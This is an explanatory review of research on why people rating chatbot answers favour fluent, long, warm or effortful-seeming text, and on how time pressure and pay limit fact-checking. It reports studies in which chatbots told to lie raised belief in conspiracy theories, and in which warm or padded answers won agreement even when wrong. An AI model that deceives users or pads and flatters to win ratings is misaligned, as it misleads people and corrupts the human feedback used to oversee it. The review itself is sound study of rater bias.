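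The researchers attribute the result to the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgment. They argue that people apply this assumption less to a conversational chatbot because it seems less like a machine, which would make them more accepting of everything it tells them, true or false. But the friendly version differed from the other in several ways, and it isn't clear which mattered. The study measured trust and credibility, so it doesn't show how often people could have picked out the false claims if asked to. Participants who used a button to check the claims trusted the chatbot less afterwards, which suggests that they hadn't already recognized the claims as false.

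In a different experiment, reported in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had participants take a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot that sometimes gave them false information. The chatbot was polite to some participants and neutral to others. Using signal detection analysis, the researchers found that people with the polite chatbot were modestly better at recognizing its hallucinations.

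These two results are compatible. Liao and Sundar measured how much people trusted a chatbot, and Pak and colleagues measured how well people distinguished its true information from false. A pleasant manner could raise trust in general and also keep people engaged enough to notice errors. The tasks also differed. People taking a quiz expect to find out whether each answer is right, so they have a reason to evaluate every suggestion. Politeness is also different from small talk or confidence, since a phrase such as "you might want to consider" is polite but signals doubt.

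### Readers who notice serious errors

People can recognize false answers under some conditions. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 participants answers that were genuine, slightly wrong or seriously wrong. On average, participants rated the genuine answers most accurate and the seriously wrong ones least accurate. Their willingness to like or share the answers followed the same order.

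Wu and Aji's crowdworkers also scored correct answers above those with several major errors when both were 100 words long. But they scored the answer with major errors higher when the correct one was half as long and, by a narrow margin, when the correct one had grammar mistakes. Nahar and colleagues didn't compare false answers with short or clumsy true ones, and they asked about accuracy rather than overall quality. Raters seem to do reasonably well when errors are serious and they only have to judge accuracy, and much worse when the false answer has some other advantage.

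Some participants also saw a warning about possible hallucinations. The warning lowered their accuracy ratings for slightly and seriously wrong answers, but not significantly for genuine ones. If it had only made people more suspicious, it would have lowered the ratings of genuine answers too, so the participants seem to have used knowledge they already had but hadn't applied. Because participants were told what to look for, the experiment can't show how often people notice errors in everyday use, where most answers are correct and nobody tells them that one may be false.

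Even when people don't recognize false claims, they may change their minds after learning the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory, and they reported greater trust in AI afterwards.

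These ratings don't isolate the effect of false statements, because the two chatbots also argued for opposite conclusions. A story about a hidden plot may contain more that is new to people than an explanation of why there is no plot. But when Costello and colleagues instructed the chatbot to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies, so false or misleading claims probably accounted for much of its earlier success. Participants who thought they had learned a lot may have credited the chatbot for claims it had made up.

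Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. This is similar to showing Anna and Ben a food safety page, and most participants responded as Anna would. However, reading an accurate translation barely changed how much Martindale and Carpuat's participants trusted a misleading one, so the correction may need to be explicit. Costello and colleagues also found that large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued against a theory than when it promoted one.

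## Why ease of reading and signs of effort raise ratings

A rater who can't tell whether an answer is right may judge it by how smoothly it reads and how much work seems to have gone into it, since both are easy to notice. Processing fluency is the ease with which a reader takes in a text, and a reader can mistake this ease for a sign of truth or quality. The effort heuristic is the tendency to judge something better because it seems to have taken more work. Psychologists developed both ideas in experiments with city names, admission essays, poems and paintings. Few experiments have tested either idea on chatbot text, so applying them to chatbots mostly means inferring from experiments on other material.

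### From an easy read to a good rating

According to the fluency account, readers find it slightly pleasant when a text is easy to take in and slightly unpleasant when it is hard. They don't know exactly where this feeling comes from and attribute it to whatever they are judging. An easy statement therefore seems truer when they are judging truth, and the writer of an easy text seems more intelligent when they are judging intelligence. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, cite experiments in which people liked things more when they were easy to perceive, and were more likely to believe statements that were easy to perceive.

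Many things that make a message easier to process have nothing to do with what it claims. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the contrast between print and background, the legibility of handwriting and fonts, the sound quality of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. Alter and Oppenheimer's 2009 review, *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation*, argued that different kinds of ease affect judgments in much the same way.

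In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, the psychologists Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in red or blue and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the easily read statements true more often than chance would predict, but not the others. Color has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so this experiment isolates the effect of easy reading better than a comparison of two differently worded texts could.

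The effect was 0.13 standard deviations, below even the 0.2 that psychologists usually call small. If ease improved a rater's impression of one of two otherwise equal answers by that much, the easier answer would win about 54% of comparisons. Repetition, which also makes a statement easier to take in, has a larger effect on perceived truth, averaging 0.49 across 70 studies. Chatbot answers often repeat their main claim in a closing summary, as the padded egg answer does, and this could make the claim more believable, though the repetition experiments didn't use chatbot answers.

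Readers probably learn to connect ease of reading with truth, and they can also learn the opposite. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate easily processed statements with falsehood. The usual link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from color contrast. Raters might therefore come to distrust smooth prose, but only if they keep finding errors in well-written answers.

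### Needlessly long words

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford students, and 86.4% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer then tested whether it has that effect.

Oppenheimer took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate programs in English literature and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. In a middle version, he replaced only every third one. Each of 71 students read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were. Their answers were scored from –7 (a fully confident rejection) to 7 (a fully confident acceptance). In the next two experiments, students rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. The second experiment used two published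 translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. The third used a sociology abstract full of long words and a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced many of them with shorter ones.

| Text | Students | Simpler version | More complex version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal statement (–7 to 7) | 71 | 0.67 | –0.17 (some words replaced), –2.1 (all replaced) |
| Descartes, author named (1 to 7) | 39 in both groups | 6.5 | 5.6 |
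| Descartes, author not named (1 to 7) | 39 in both groups | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology abstract (1 to 7) | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |

The simpler text did better every time. Automatic word replacement may have made the personal statements worse as well as harder to read, because a synonym from a thesaurus often doesn't quite fit. But the sociology abstract scored higher after automatic replacement simplified it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the replacement itself spoiled the text. Difficulty also seems to explain much of the effect in the first experiment. The correlation between complexity and admission ratings was –0.24, and it shrank to –0.14 when the analysis controlled for how hard the students had found the text.

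The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports all three main results as significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, where p is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if complexity had no effect. But its test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05. Three borderline results in the same direction are better evidence than one, though researchers can also get such results by trying several analyses and reporting the most favorable.

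In Oppenheimer's last two experiments, readers judged a text's author less intelligent when the font was hard to read. When the difficulty had an obvious cause unrelated to the author, however, they overcorrected for it and judged the author more intelligent. A rater who notices how slick a chatbot's answer is might similarly mark it down too far, although the experiment tested difficult texts rather than slick ones.

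Bharadwaj and colleagues tested jargon in chatbot answers and found that raters strongly preferred the plainer version, which agrees with Oppenheimer's results. Jargon had a much larger effect in their test than the color of a sentence had on perceived truth, probably because jargon can make a text hard to understand as well as slower to read.

Related research on ease has been hard to replicate. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a talk by John Krosnick about a project that repeated 12 experiments with a large, nationally representative sample. Eleven replicated, and the one that failed tested ease of retrieval, the tendency to judge by how easily examples come to mind. This failure is a reason for caution about the studies of color and vocabulary, but it doesn't refute them, because recalling examples is different from reading.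 Caution is especially warranted because both studies appeared before 2011, when psychologists began to confront how often researchers in the field had searched their data for significant results.

### Chatbot text that reads more easily

In the most direct test of the fluency account with chatbot text, readers found ChatGPT's writing easier to read but did not trust it more. For *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) took the introductions of four Wikipedia articles, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. They had ChatGPT write an article of about the same length on each topic and found no major errors in its text. Each of 606 participants read two texts by people and two by ChatGPT, answered questions about them and rated them from 1 to 5 on adjectives such as "accurate", "honest", "clear" and "interesting".

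| | ChatGPT | Wikipedia | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity (median) | 4.50 | 4.33 | Yes |
| Engagement (median) | 4.00 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Competence (median) | 4.33 | 4.33 | No |
| Trustworthiness (median) | 4.33 | 4.17 | No |

Engagement ratings differed significantly even though the medians were equal, because the test used the full set of ratings. Participants took about 5% less time per word to read ChatGPT's texts and made no more mistakes on the questions. Some participants saw the texts formatted as a ChatGPT conversation, others as a Wikipedia page and the rest as plain text, but the format made no significant difference to the ratings.

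This supports the first step of the fluency account, because ChatGPT's texts were easier to read. It doesn't support the last step, in which readers attribute that ease to accuracy or honesty. The experiment may have been poorly suited to detecting that step. Participants already rated the Wikipedia texts above 4 out of 5 for competence and trustworthiness, which left little room for higher ratings, and the difference in reading time was small. They also rated one text at a time. According to earlier research that Oppenheimer cites, ease affects judgment most when it is surprising, and a rater who reads a clumsy answer next to a smooth one is more likely to be surprised by the difference.

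In the Radboud experiment, eloquence seemed to make up for false information. This fits the fluency explanation better, though the chatbots may have differed in more than fluency.

### Hours of work on poems and paintings

Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues tested the effort heuristic in 2004 by varying how long people believed a work had taken to make. Readers rated a poem higher, and thought a magazine would pay more for it, when they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it rather than four. In another experiment, participants rated two abstract paintings, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*, and then compared them. Half were told that *12 Lines* had taken four hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half were told the reverse. The group told that *12 Lines* had taken longer preferred it, while the other group tended to prefer *Big Abstract*. People who considered themselves art experts relied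 on the stated hours as much as the others did.

In the last experiment, participants rated pictures of medieval arms and armor, and were told that a blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on the final piece. The longer time raised ratings, and raised them more when the picture was blurry. Effort seems to matter most to people who can't judge the quality for themselves. A rater judging an answer about an unfamiliar subject is in a similar position, because they can read the answer but can't tell whether it is accurate.

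Attempts to repeat the first two experiments had mixed results, according to *The effort heuristic*, a summary by FORRT, which keeps a catalog of replications. Ziano and colleagues (2023) recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and confirmed the result for the paintings but not for the poem. A revised version of the poem experiment on Prolific also had mixed results. The painting experiment is closer to a pairwise comparison because each participant saw two works that differed in apparent effort, while someone who reads a single poem has to decide whether 18 hours is a lot.

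People don't always take effort as a sign of quality. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) prompted participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. Participants inferred high quality from hard work only when prompted to think that good art takes effort. People who think it takes talent may even see long hours as a sign that the artist lacks it.

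In all these experiments, the researchers stated or controlled the information about effort. Chatbot Arena doesn't tell visitors how hard each chatbot worked. To apply the effort heuristic to its votes, we have to assume that visitors infer effort from length, structure or detail.

### More arguments, longer explanations and longer essays

Readers can also reward quantity without thinking about effort, because they may assume that a proposal with many reasons behind it must be good. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, for introducing a new exam. Students who didn't expect to take the exam found nine arguments more convincing than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who might have to take it found nine more convincing only if the arguments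 were strong.

A crowdworker judging answers to a stranger's question has about as much at stake as the first group of students. Someone asking whether the eggs in their own fridge are safe has more reason to consider each claim. If the result carries over to chatbots, padding should appeal more to paid raters than to people asking their own questions. Differences in pay, reading time and questions could hide this effect, so a fair test would need to give both groups the same answers.

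In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that people were more satisfied with longer explanations of psychological findings. Irrelevant information about the brain also raised ratings, separately from length. Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations raised confidence in chatbot answers. Neither result shows whether readers thought the longer explanations had taken more work.

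The largest body of evidence comes from school essays, because examiners have been grading them for decades. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) report in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* that most studies in an earlier review found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between essay length and score. Word count accounted for 39% of the variation in essay scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. In primary schools, length correlated at 0.62 with overall quality but at only 0.09 with correct grammar and spelling, so longer essays evidently scored well for other reasons.

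Students who write more may also write better. To separate the effect of length from that of ability, Fleckenstein and colleagues analyzed 2,389 essays by students aged about 17 or 18 in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to argue in English about whether relating well to students matters more for a teacher than knowing the subject. The essays averaged 311 words and ranged from 41 to 727, and experienced raters scored each one from 0 to 5. Longer essays got higher scores even after the researchers accounted for the students' English grades, reading and listening skills, and confidence in their writing. This could be length bias, but the students who wrote more may also have developed their arguments further, which the raters were instructed to reward.

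A second study came closer to isolating length. The researchers had 84 trainee teachers grade essays chosen so that length was unrelated to the experts' scores. The trainees tended to undervalue length compared with the experts.

The trainees may have rated long essays lower than short ones with the same expert score because they didn't recognize that length can reflect real achievement in a timed foreign-language essay. Or the experts may have been biased toward length themselves. In that case, a long essay with a score of 3 is weaker than a short one with the same score, and the trainees were right to rate it lower. Either way, the result shows that a preference for length isn't universal, even among people grading the same essays with the same criteria.

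Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the link between length and scores. In two earlier studies that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite, scores followed length slightly more closely among experienced raters than among novices. They also describe research in which teachers gave lower marks to essays with more language errors, even on criteria that concerned only content. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects ratings of another. The fluency account may explain this, since spelling mistakes interrupt reading, but a teacher may also assume that a student who can't spell hasn't understood the subject.

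### A long, dense answer against a short, clear one

Adding words can make an answer look more laborious while also making it slower to read. The two accounts then predict opposite ratings. Consider a 33-word answer to the egg question that gives no more information than "About a week, peeled or unpeeled":

> Hard-boiled eggs keep for about a week in the refrigerator, peeled or unpeeled.

At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, the dense answer would take about eight seconds to read and the short one less than two. The dense answer will probably take longer than that, because the reader has to work out that "removal of the shell" means peeling. The fluency account predicts that raters will prefer the short answer, while the effort heuristic predicts that they will prefer the dense one.

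Length doesn't always cause this conflict. The padded answer, which opens with "Great question!", has 45 words but is easy to read. It takes longer overall without being any harder from one sentence to the next. Most experiments on fluency vary how hard each sentence is, not how many sentences there are, so they don't clearly predict a penalty for easy padding. Comparing these three answers would help to separate the accounts:

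| Comparison | If only ease matters | If only apparent effort matters |
|---|---|---|
| Short against dense | Short wins | Dense wins |
| Short against padded | About even, or short wins | Padded wins |
| Padded against dense | Padded wins | Depends on which looks more laborious |

Whether a long, dense answer beats a short one may depend on how closely people read. A rater can see at a glance that an answer is longer, but has to read it to learn that it is difficult. Suppose that, among people who read properly, the dense answer gains 0.3 points on the Bradley-Terry scale for apparent effort and loses 0.5 for difficulty. It would win about 45% of their votes. If it lost only 0.1 points for difficulty among people who skim, it would win about 55% of theirs. With equal numbers of both kinds of rater, each answer would get half the votes, and researchers might wrongly conclude that neither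 ease nor effort mattered.

The available evidence suggests that ease of reading raises attentive readers' ratings more than signs of effort do. Readers preferred the easier Descartes translation, which had 82 words, to the harder one, which had 98. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters also tended to reject padded chatbot answers. Arena voters tend to prefer longer answers, but we can't tell from their votes whether apparent effort was the reason.

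Being hard to read can sometimes make a text seem better. Oppenheimer gives two possible reasons. Readers who assume that the author wrote as simply as possible may conclude that the ideas are complex, and readers who struggled through a text may want to believe it was worth the effort. His students didn't show either response, but they had no personal use for the texts they read. People pursuing a goal can judge a means of achieving it more favorably when information about it is hard to process, as if anything useful had to take effort. Someone who badly wants to solve a tax problem might therefore trust a dense answer more than a clear one. None of these experiments tested that with a chatbot.

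### Whether effort should count for a machine

When people write, length is a reasonable though imperfect sign of effort. A student with 30 minutes to write uses some of that time on every extra sentence, and someone who knows little about a subject may run out of things to say. A chatbot can write 45 words instead of six in an extra fraction of a second, and it can fill a page on almost any subject. The length of its answer is better evidence of how its developers trained it than of how much care went into that answer.

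Many chatbots now do something like extra work by generating a long series of intermediate steps before answering, which often improves the answer. But a chatbot might take a minute to check a calculation and reply with one number, or produce five paragraphs almost immediately. A rater who wanted to reward this effort would need to know how much computation the chatbot had used, and more computation doesn't guarantee a better answer.

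In an article on effort in art, Arielli asks whether it makes sense to speak of "artificial effort" in works generated by AI. He proposes the term "distributed effort" for works that draw on many influences, traditions and technologies. On this view, the work behind a chatbot's answer includes that of the people who wrote its training texts and built the system. Two answers from the same chatbot share nearly all of that work, so it doesn't help a rater choose between them, though it may be a reason to admire the technology.

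Most experiments on effort and AI compare work labeled as human with work labeled as machine-made. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes studies in which people rated stories lower when they believed AI had written them. They judged a story just as harshly if they believed a person had used AI as a tool. The researchers measured perceived effort, emotional depth and other possible reasons, but perceived authenticity explained the lower ratings best. People may assume that AI stories took little effort, but this may not be the main reason they dislike them.

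In a typical pairwise comparison, the rater knows that chatbots wrote both answers, so any penalty for machine authorship applies to both equally. The effort heuristic would matter only if the longer or more detailed answer still seemed to have taken more work. Researchers could easily adapt Kruger's method to test this by showing raters the same chatbot answer and telling some that it took three seconds to produce and others that it took three minutes. They could also ask raters how much work a short answer and a padded one seem to have taken, which would show whether length suggests effort when the writer is a machine.

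Apparent effort may not raise ratings. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied everyday drawings rather than professional art. People rated a drawing lower when told that someone had put a lot of effort into it. An answer about storing eggs is more like an everyday drawing than a suit of armor, and a reader who thinks the question is simple may wonder why the answer needed so much work.

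## Time pressure and the cost of checking

When raters can't judge an answer directly, they rely on shortcuts such as how easy it is to read. They could often judge it by looking up its claims, but checking takes much longer than reading, and their deadlines and pay give them little reason to do it.

Suppose a rater has to compare two 400-word answers, and the right choice depends on five factual claims. At 240 words a minute, reading both answers takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If each claim takes two minutes to look up, checking takes another ten minutes, three times as long as reading. The time limit then decides what the rater can do:

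| Time allowed | Left after reading | Claims the rater can check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | None, with 80 words unread | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute 40 seconds | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 3 |
| 15 minutes | 11 minutes 40 seconds | 5 |

If one of the five claims is false and the rater checks three at random, the chance of finding it is 60%. If the answers were half as long and contained two or three claims in total, the rater could check them all in ten minutes. Under a fixed time limit, a rater is therefore more likely to miss errors in long answers, even when working just as hard.

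Pay can also discourage checking. Suppose a crowdworker earns 70 cents per comparison, or $14 an hour at three minutes each. A worker who reads both answers and checks all five claims would earn about $3.15 an hour. Workers paid by the hour don't lose money by checking, but they may miss their deadlines. If a developer judges raters by how often they agree with each other, a rater who finds an error that nobody else looked for may seem unreliable.

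### Deadlines and pay at Google's contractors

The best-documented deadlines come from a Bloomberg investigation of Google's Bard chatbot. *Google's AI Bot Trained by 'Scared, Stressed, Underpaid' Workers* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) reports that thousands of people working for companies such as Appen and Accenture reviewed Bard's answers. Several said the work paid as little as $14 an hour and came with minimal training. According to a passage quoted by OSNews, internal documents set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Workers without specific expertise assessed answers about medication doses and state laws.

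Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* describes one of these tasks, in which workers received a question, Bard's response, several AI-generated sentences and the sources for those sentences. Google warned in its instructions that the answers might misrepresent the evidence or add information that wasn't in it. To catch such errors, a worker would have to read the sources as well as the answer.

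The workers thought that these conditions harmed the quality of their judgments. In *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), one contractor said that a "culture of fear" got in the way of good work. In May 2023, an Appen worker warned the US Congress in a letter that the pace would make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous", according to Slashdot. Unhappy workers are more likely to talk to reporters, but the three-minute deadline appears in Google's own documents. It was the shortest deadline and may not have been typical. The many other outlets that repeated the figure all took it from Bloomberg.

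Later reporting describes somewhat longer deadlines. The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, from September 2025, describes a worker who reviewed dozens of Gemini outputs a day, with roughly ten minutes for each task. Her work included flagging violent and sexual material, so the ten minutes may not have applied to comparing long answers. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports pay of $16 to $21 an hour for raters at GlobalLogic, another Google contractor. One rater said she felt pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google replied that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models. Even so, hurried ratings could make those measurements less accurate.

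Conditions probably vary even within Google's workforce. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors, though Google doesn't publish a figure. The reports contain little information about other developers.

Researchers sometimes give their raters more time. The Berkeley students spent three to five minutes rechecking each Chatbot Arena pair. That could be enough time to check two short answers that differ on one fact, but not the two 400-word answers in the example.

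### Giving people an easy way to check

If raters skip checks because checking takes too long, making it quicker should lead them to check more. Liao and Sundar tested this in the Penn State experiment with a fake health assistant. They gave two groups a button that showed whether evidence supported the chatbot's claims. One group had to click it before continuing, and the other could choose whether to. A third group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and a fourth saw neither the button nor the icon.

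The warning icon alone did not make people more skeptical. According to McVerry, trust in the chatbot fell only among participants who clicked a button to run a check, and they were also less likely to accept its false claims. Slightly more than half of the participants who had this option skipped it, even though it took only one click and the chatbot was giving health advice.

People who click an optional button may already have doubts, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. The group that had to click provides better evidence, because its members didn't choose to check, but McVerry doesn't report that group's results separately.

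In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied a more realistic kind of check. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, which were wrong half the time. Participants could open a web search with one click or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Most participants either always checked or never did: 82 people visited at least one website other than an AI tool on all six questions, and 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Participants did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. A longer deadline might therefore help raters who already want to check but do little for the rest.

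Checking didn't always help, either. Participants who visited a greater number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. The study deliberately used questions on which sources conflict, such as which non-primate animals first recognized themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but many websites credit Asian elephants, whose later study became more famous. For a claim like this, two minutes of checking may only turn up a second source with the same mistake.

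Participants also had little time and little to gain from checking. They took an average of 20 minutes on the whole survey, including the questionnaires, so they can't have averaged more than 200 seconds per question. They earned £12.50 an hour, plus £0.10 per question for accuracy. That reward equals about 29 seconds of pay, which is less time than a proper check would take.

The study also tested whether a warm style makes people check less. For half the participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional language, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. This did not significantly change how often people checked. But participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot was warm.

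Yazan and colleagues emphasize that warmth significantly increased agreement only with wrong answers, but its estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance. Warmth may have made people more accepting of everything the chatbot told them. The warm answers also had an extra opening and closing, much like the padded egg answer, so the effect could come partly from length. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the browser extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

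### Following wrong advice with more time or more money

None of these studies varied how much time people had. Shaw and Nave (2026) did so in one experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* and varied the incentives in another. Their participants solved seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot for help, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

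In the experiment on time, 485 people had either 30 seconds per puzzle or no limit. In the experiment on incentives, 450 people either received nothing extra or earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer. Those who could earn the bonus also found out immediately whether each answer was right. When participants consulted the chatbot, they rejected its advice this often:

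| Condition | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| No time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% |
| No bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% |

Removing the time limit did not lead people to reject more wrong advice, but it did help them solve puzzles on their own. On a puzzle without the chatbot, 46.9% of those with unlimited time answered correctly, compared with 32.6% of those with 30 seconds. Across all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people rejected wrong advice and then found the right answer about 18% of the time under ordinary conditions and 6% of the time with the 30-second limit. More time seems to have done little to make people suspicious of the advice, but to have helped those who already were. The 30-second results are hard to interpret exactly because people who ran out of time counted as having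 answered incorrectly.

The bonus and feedback had a much larger effect. People rejected wrong advice twice as often and correct advice slightly less often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting correct advice as a false alarm, *d′* rises from about 0.3 to 1.2. But they still followed the wrong advice more than half the time.

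Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which one helped. The feedback may have mattered a great deal, since participants learned from it that the chatbot was often wrong. Raters rarely get it, because most of the questions they see have no answer key. A developer could include some answer pairs with known errors and tell raters when they miss one.

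Money may help too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that people who could earn money for correct answers asked for AI advice less often and answered more accurately. Access to AI advice also made people much less willing to say they didn't know, and the payments didn't fully reverse this. In a pairwise comparison, a rater who can't check either answer might do best to admit it, but many rating forms require a choice.

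These experiments are only a rough guide to how raters behave. Checking the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle takes simple arithmetic, while checking a drug dose means finding a reliable source. A thirty-second limit, compared with unlimited time, may also make little difference when people solve puzzles but a large difference when they compare two long answers. Participants were deciding whether to take advice, not which of two texts was better, so the results don't measure a preference for length.

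### Evaluators facing denser answers

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, looked at longer texts. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds, and two analysts then examined their judgments. Oliveira and colleagues report that the evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. The evaluators tended to be more satisfied with answers with more text and more references, even when the references were poor, and often treated irrelevant details as a bonus.

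One question was about the rights of delayed bus passengers. The four answers had 386, 910, 914 and 1,551 words. Reading them all at 240 words a minute would take almost 16 minutes, not counting time to check references. In another case, Gemini correctly stated that a supposed UNESCO charter did not exist, but then listed changes connected with it. None of the evaluators reported the problem.

All the evaluators and analysts were members of the research team, and most of their evidence is examples. The questions and rating forms changed in every round, and the researchers cut the number of questions from ten to seven and then six, partly to reduce the effort required. In the last round, they deliberately asked about things that didn't exist and replaced detailed scores with yes-or-no checks, so the density of the answers was far from the only difference between rounds. The study believably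 describes how tired evaluators might judge long answers, but it can't establish that density or fatigue caused them to rely on length.

### Testing whether more time reduces the length preference

None of these studies gave raters different amounts of time at random and measured how their preference for longer answers changed. Doing so would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign raters to have two, five or 15 minutes per comparison, and show every group the same pairs:

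| Pair | What a change with more time would show |
|---|---|
| Short answer against a padded version with the same facts | Whether time affects length bias |
| Short correct answer against a long wrong one | Whether time helps accuracy win against length |
| Correct and wrong answers of equal length | Whether time helps raters find errors when length can't influence them |

Half of each group could also earn a bonus for choosing the answer without a planted error, which would separate the effect of having time to check from the effect of having a reason to. The researchers should pay everyone for the full time allowed, so that nobody gains by finishing early, and record how long raters spend and what they look up. They should still compare groups by assigned time rather than time used, because people who choose to work slowly may also differ from others in other ways.

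If the padded answer won 55% of comparisons in the two-minute group and 50% in the 15-minute group, the study would need about 1,570 votes per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each rater judged several pairs, since one person's votes tend to be alike.

More time wouldn't necessarily weaken raters' preference for longer answers. Raters in a hurry may choose the longer answer because they can see its length at a glance, or the shorter one because it is the only one they can finish. With 15 minutes, they might notice that the padding adds nothing, or they might have more patience for it.

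## Whether experts are less swayed than crowdworkers

Length and polish might influence domain experts less than crowdworkers, because someone who knows a subject can notice an error without looking anything up and can tell useful detail from filler. If so, when both groups judge the same pairs of answers, making one answer longer or more polished should change the experts' choices less than the crowdworkers'.

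### What counts as being less swayed

Experts and crowdworkers have to judge the same pairs, because experts often get harder questions, which tend to need longer answers. The answers in each pair should also have the same content. Suppose food scientists and crowdworkers compare the egg answers. If 60% of the crowdworkers and 50% of the scientists prefer the padded answer to the short one, the scientists are less biased toward length. But if 82% of the crowdworkers and 90% of the scientists prefer the fuller answer, the scientists may know better how much the advice about refrigerating eggs within two hours matters.

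Pairs with an error are harder to interpret. Suppose that both groups compare the short correct answer with a wrong one, which is either short or long:

| Wrong answer | Crowdworkers who choose it | Food scientists who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| "About three weeks" | 35% | 5% |
| The 45-word version with an explanation | 45% | 7% |

The longer version's win rate rises by ten percentage points among crowdworkers and only two among scientists, but its odds of winning rise by roughly half in both groups, so the extra text has about the same effect on the Bradley-Terry scale. The scientists are so sure of the facts that the extra text rarely changes their choice. This makes them less likely to choose long wrong answers, but padding can still sway them when both answers are correct or when they don't know the relevant fact. Consistent with this, the experts in *Style Over Substance* caught factual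 errors better than crowdworkers did but preferred longer answers more strongly when judging helpfulness.

Studies more often report how much experts and crowdworkers agree, which doesn't show whether experts are less swayed by length. If the two groups choose the same answer in 80 of 100 pairs, the crowdworkers might choose the longer answer in all of the other 20, or each group might choose it in ten. Agreement is 80% either way, but crowdworkers favor longer answers more than experts do only in the first case. High agreement among experts doesn't show that they resist length either, because experts who always picked the longer answer would agree perfectly.

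### Knowledge, care and practice

Raters whom studies call experts can differ from crowdworkers in subject knowledge, in the care and time they give to each pair of answers, and in practice at judging texts. These don't always go together. A contractor who has compared thousands of chatbot answers may know no pharmacology, while a professor of pharmacology may be new to comparing answers and rush through the task.

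If knowledge helps raters resist the appeal of length and polish, a developer needs specialists, who are scarce. If care or practice is enough, the developer could give its existing raters more time or better training.

Researchers could isolate the effect of knowledge by asking biologists and historians to judge the same pairs of answers from both fields. Each expert would be a layperson in the other's field, while pay, deadline and rating experience would stay the same. If biologists chose padded answers less often in biology than in history, and historians did the reverse, knowledge would be the likely reason.

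### Comparing raters with more and less expertise

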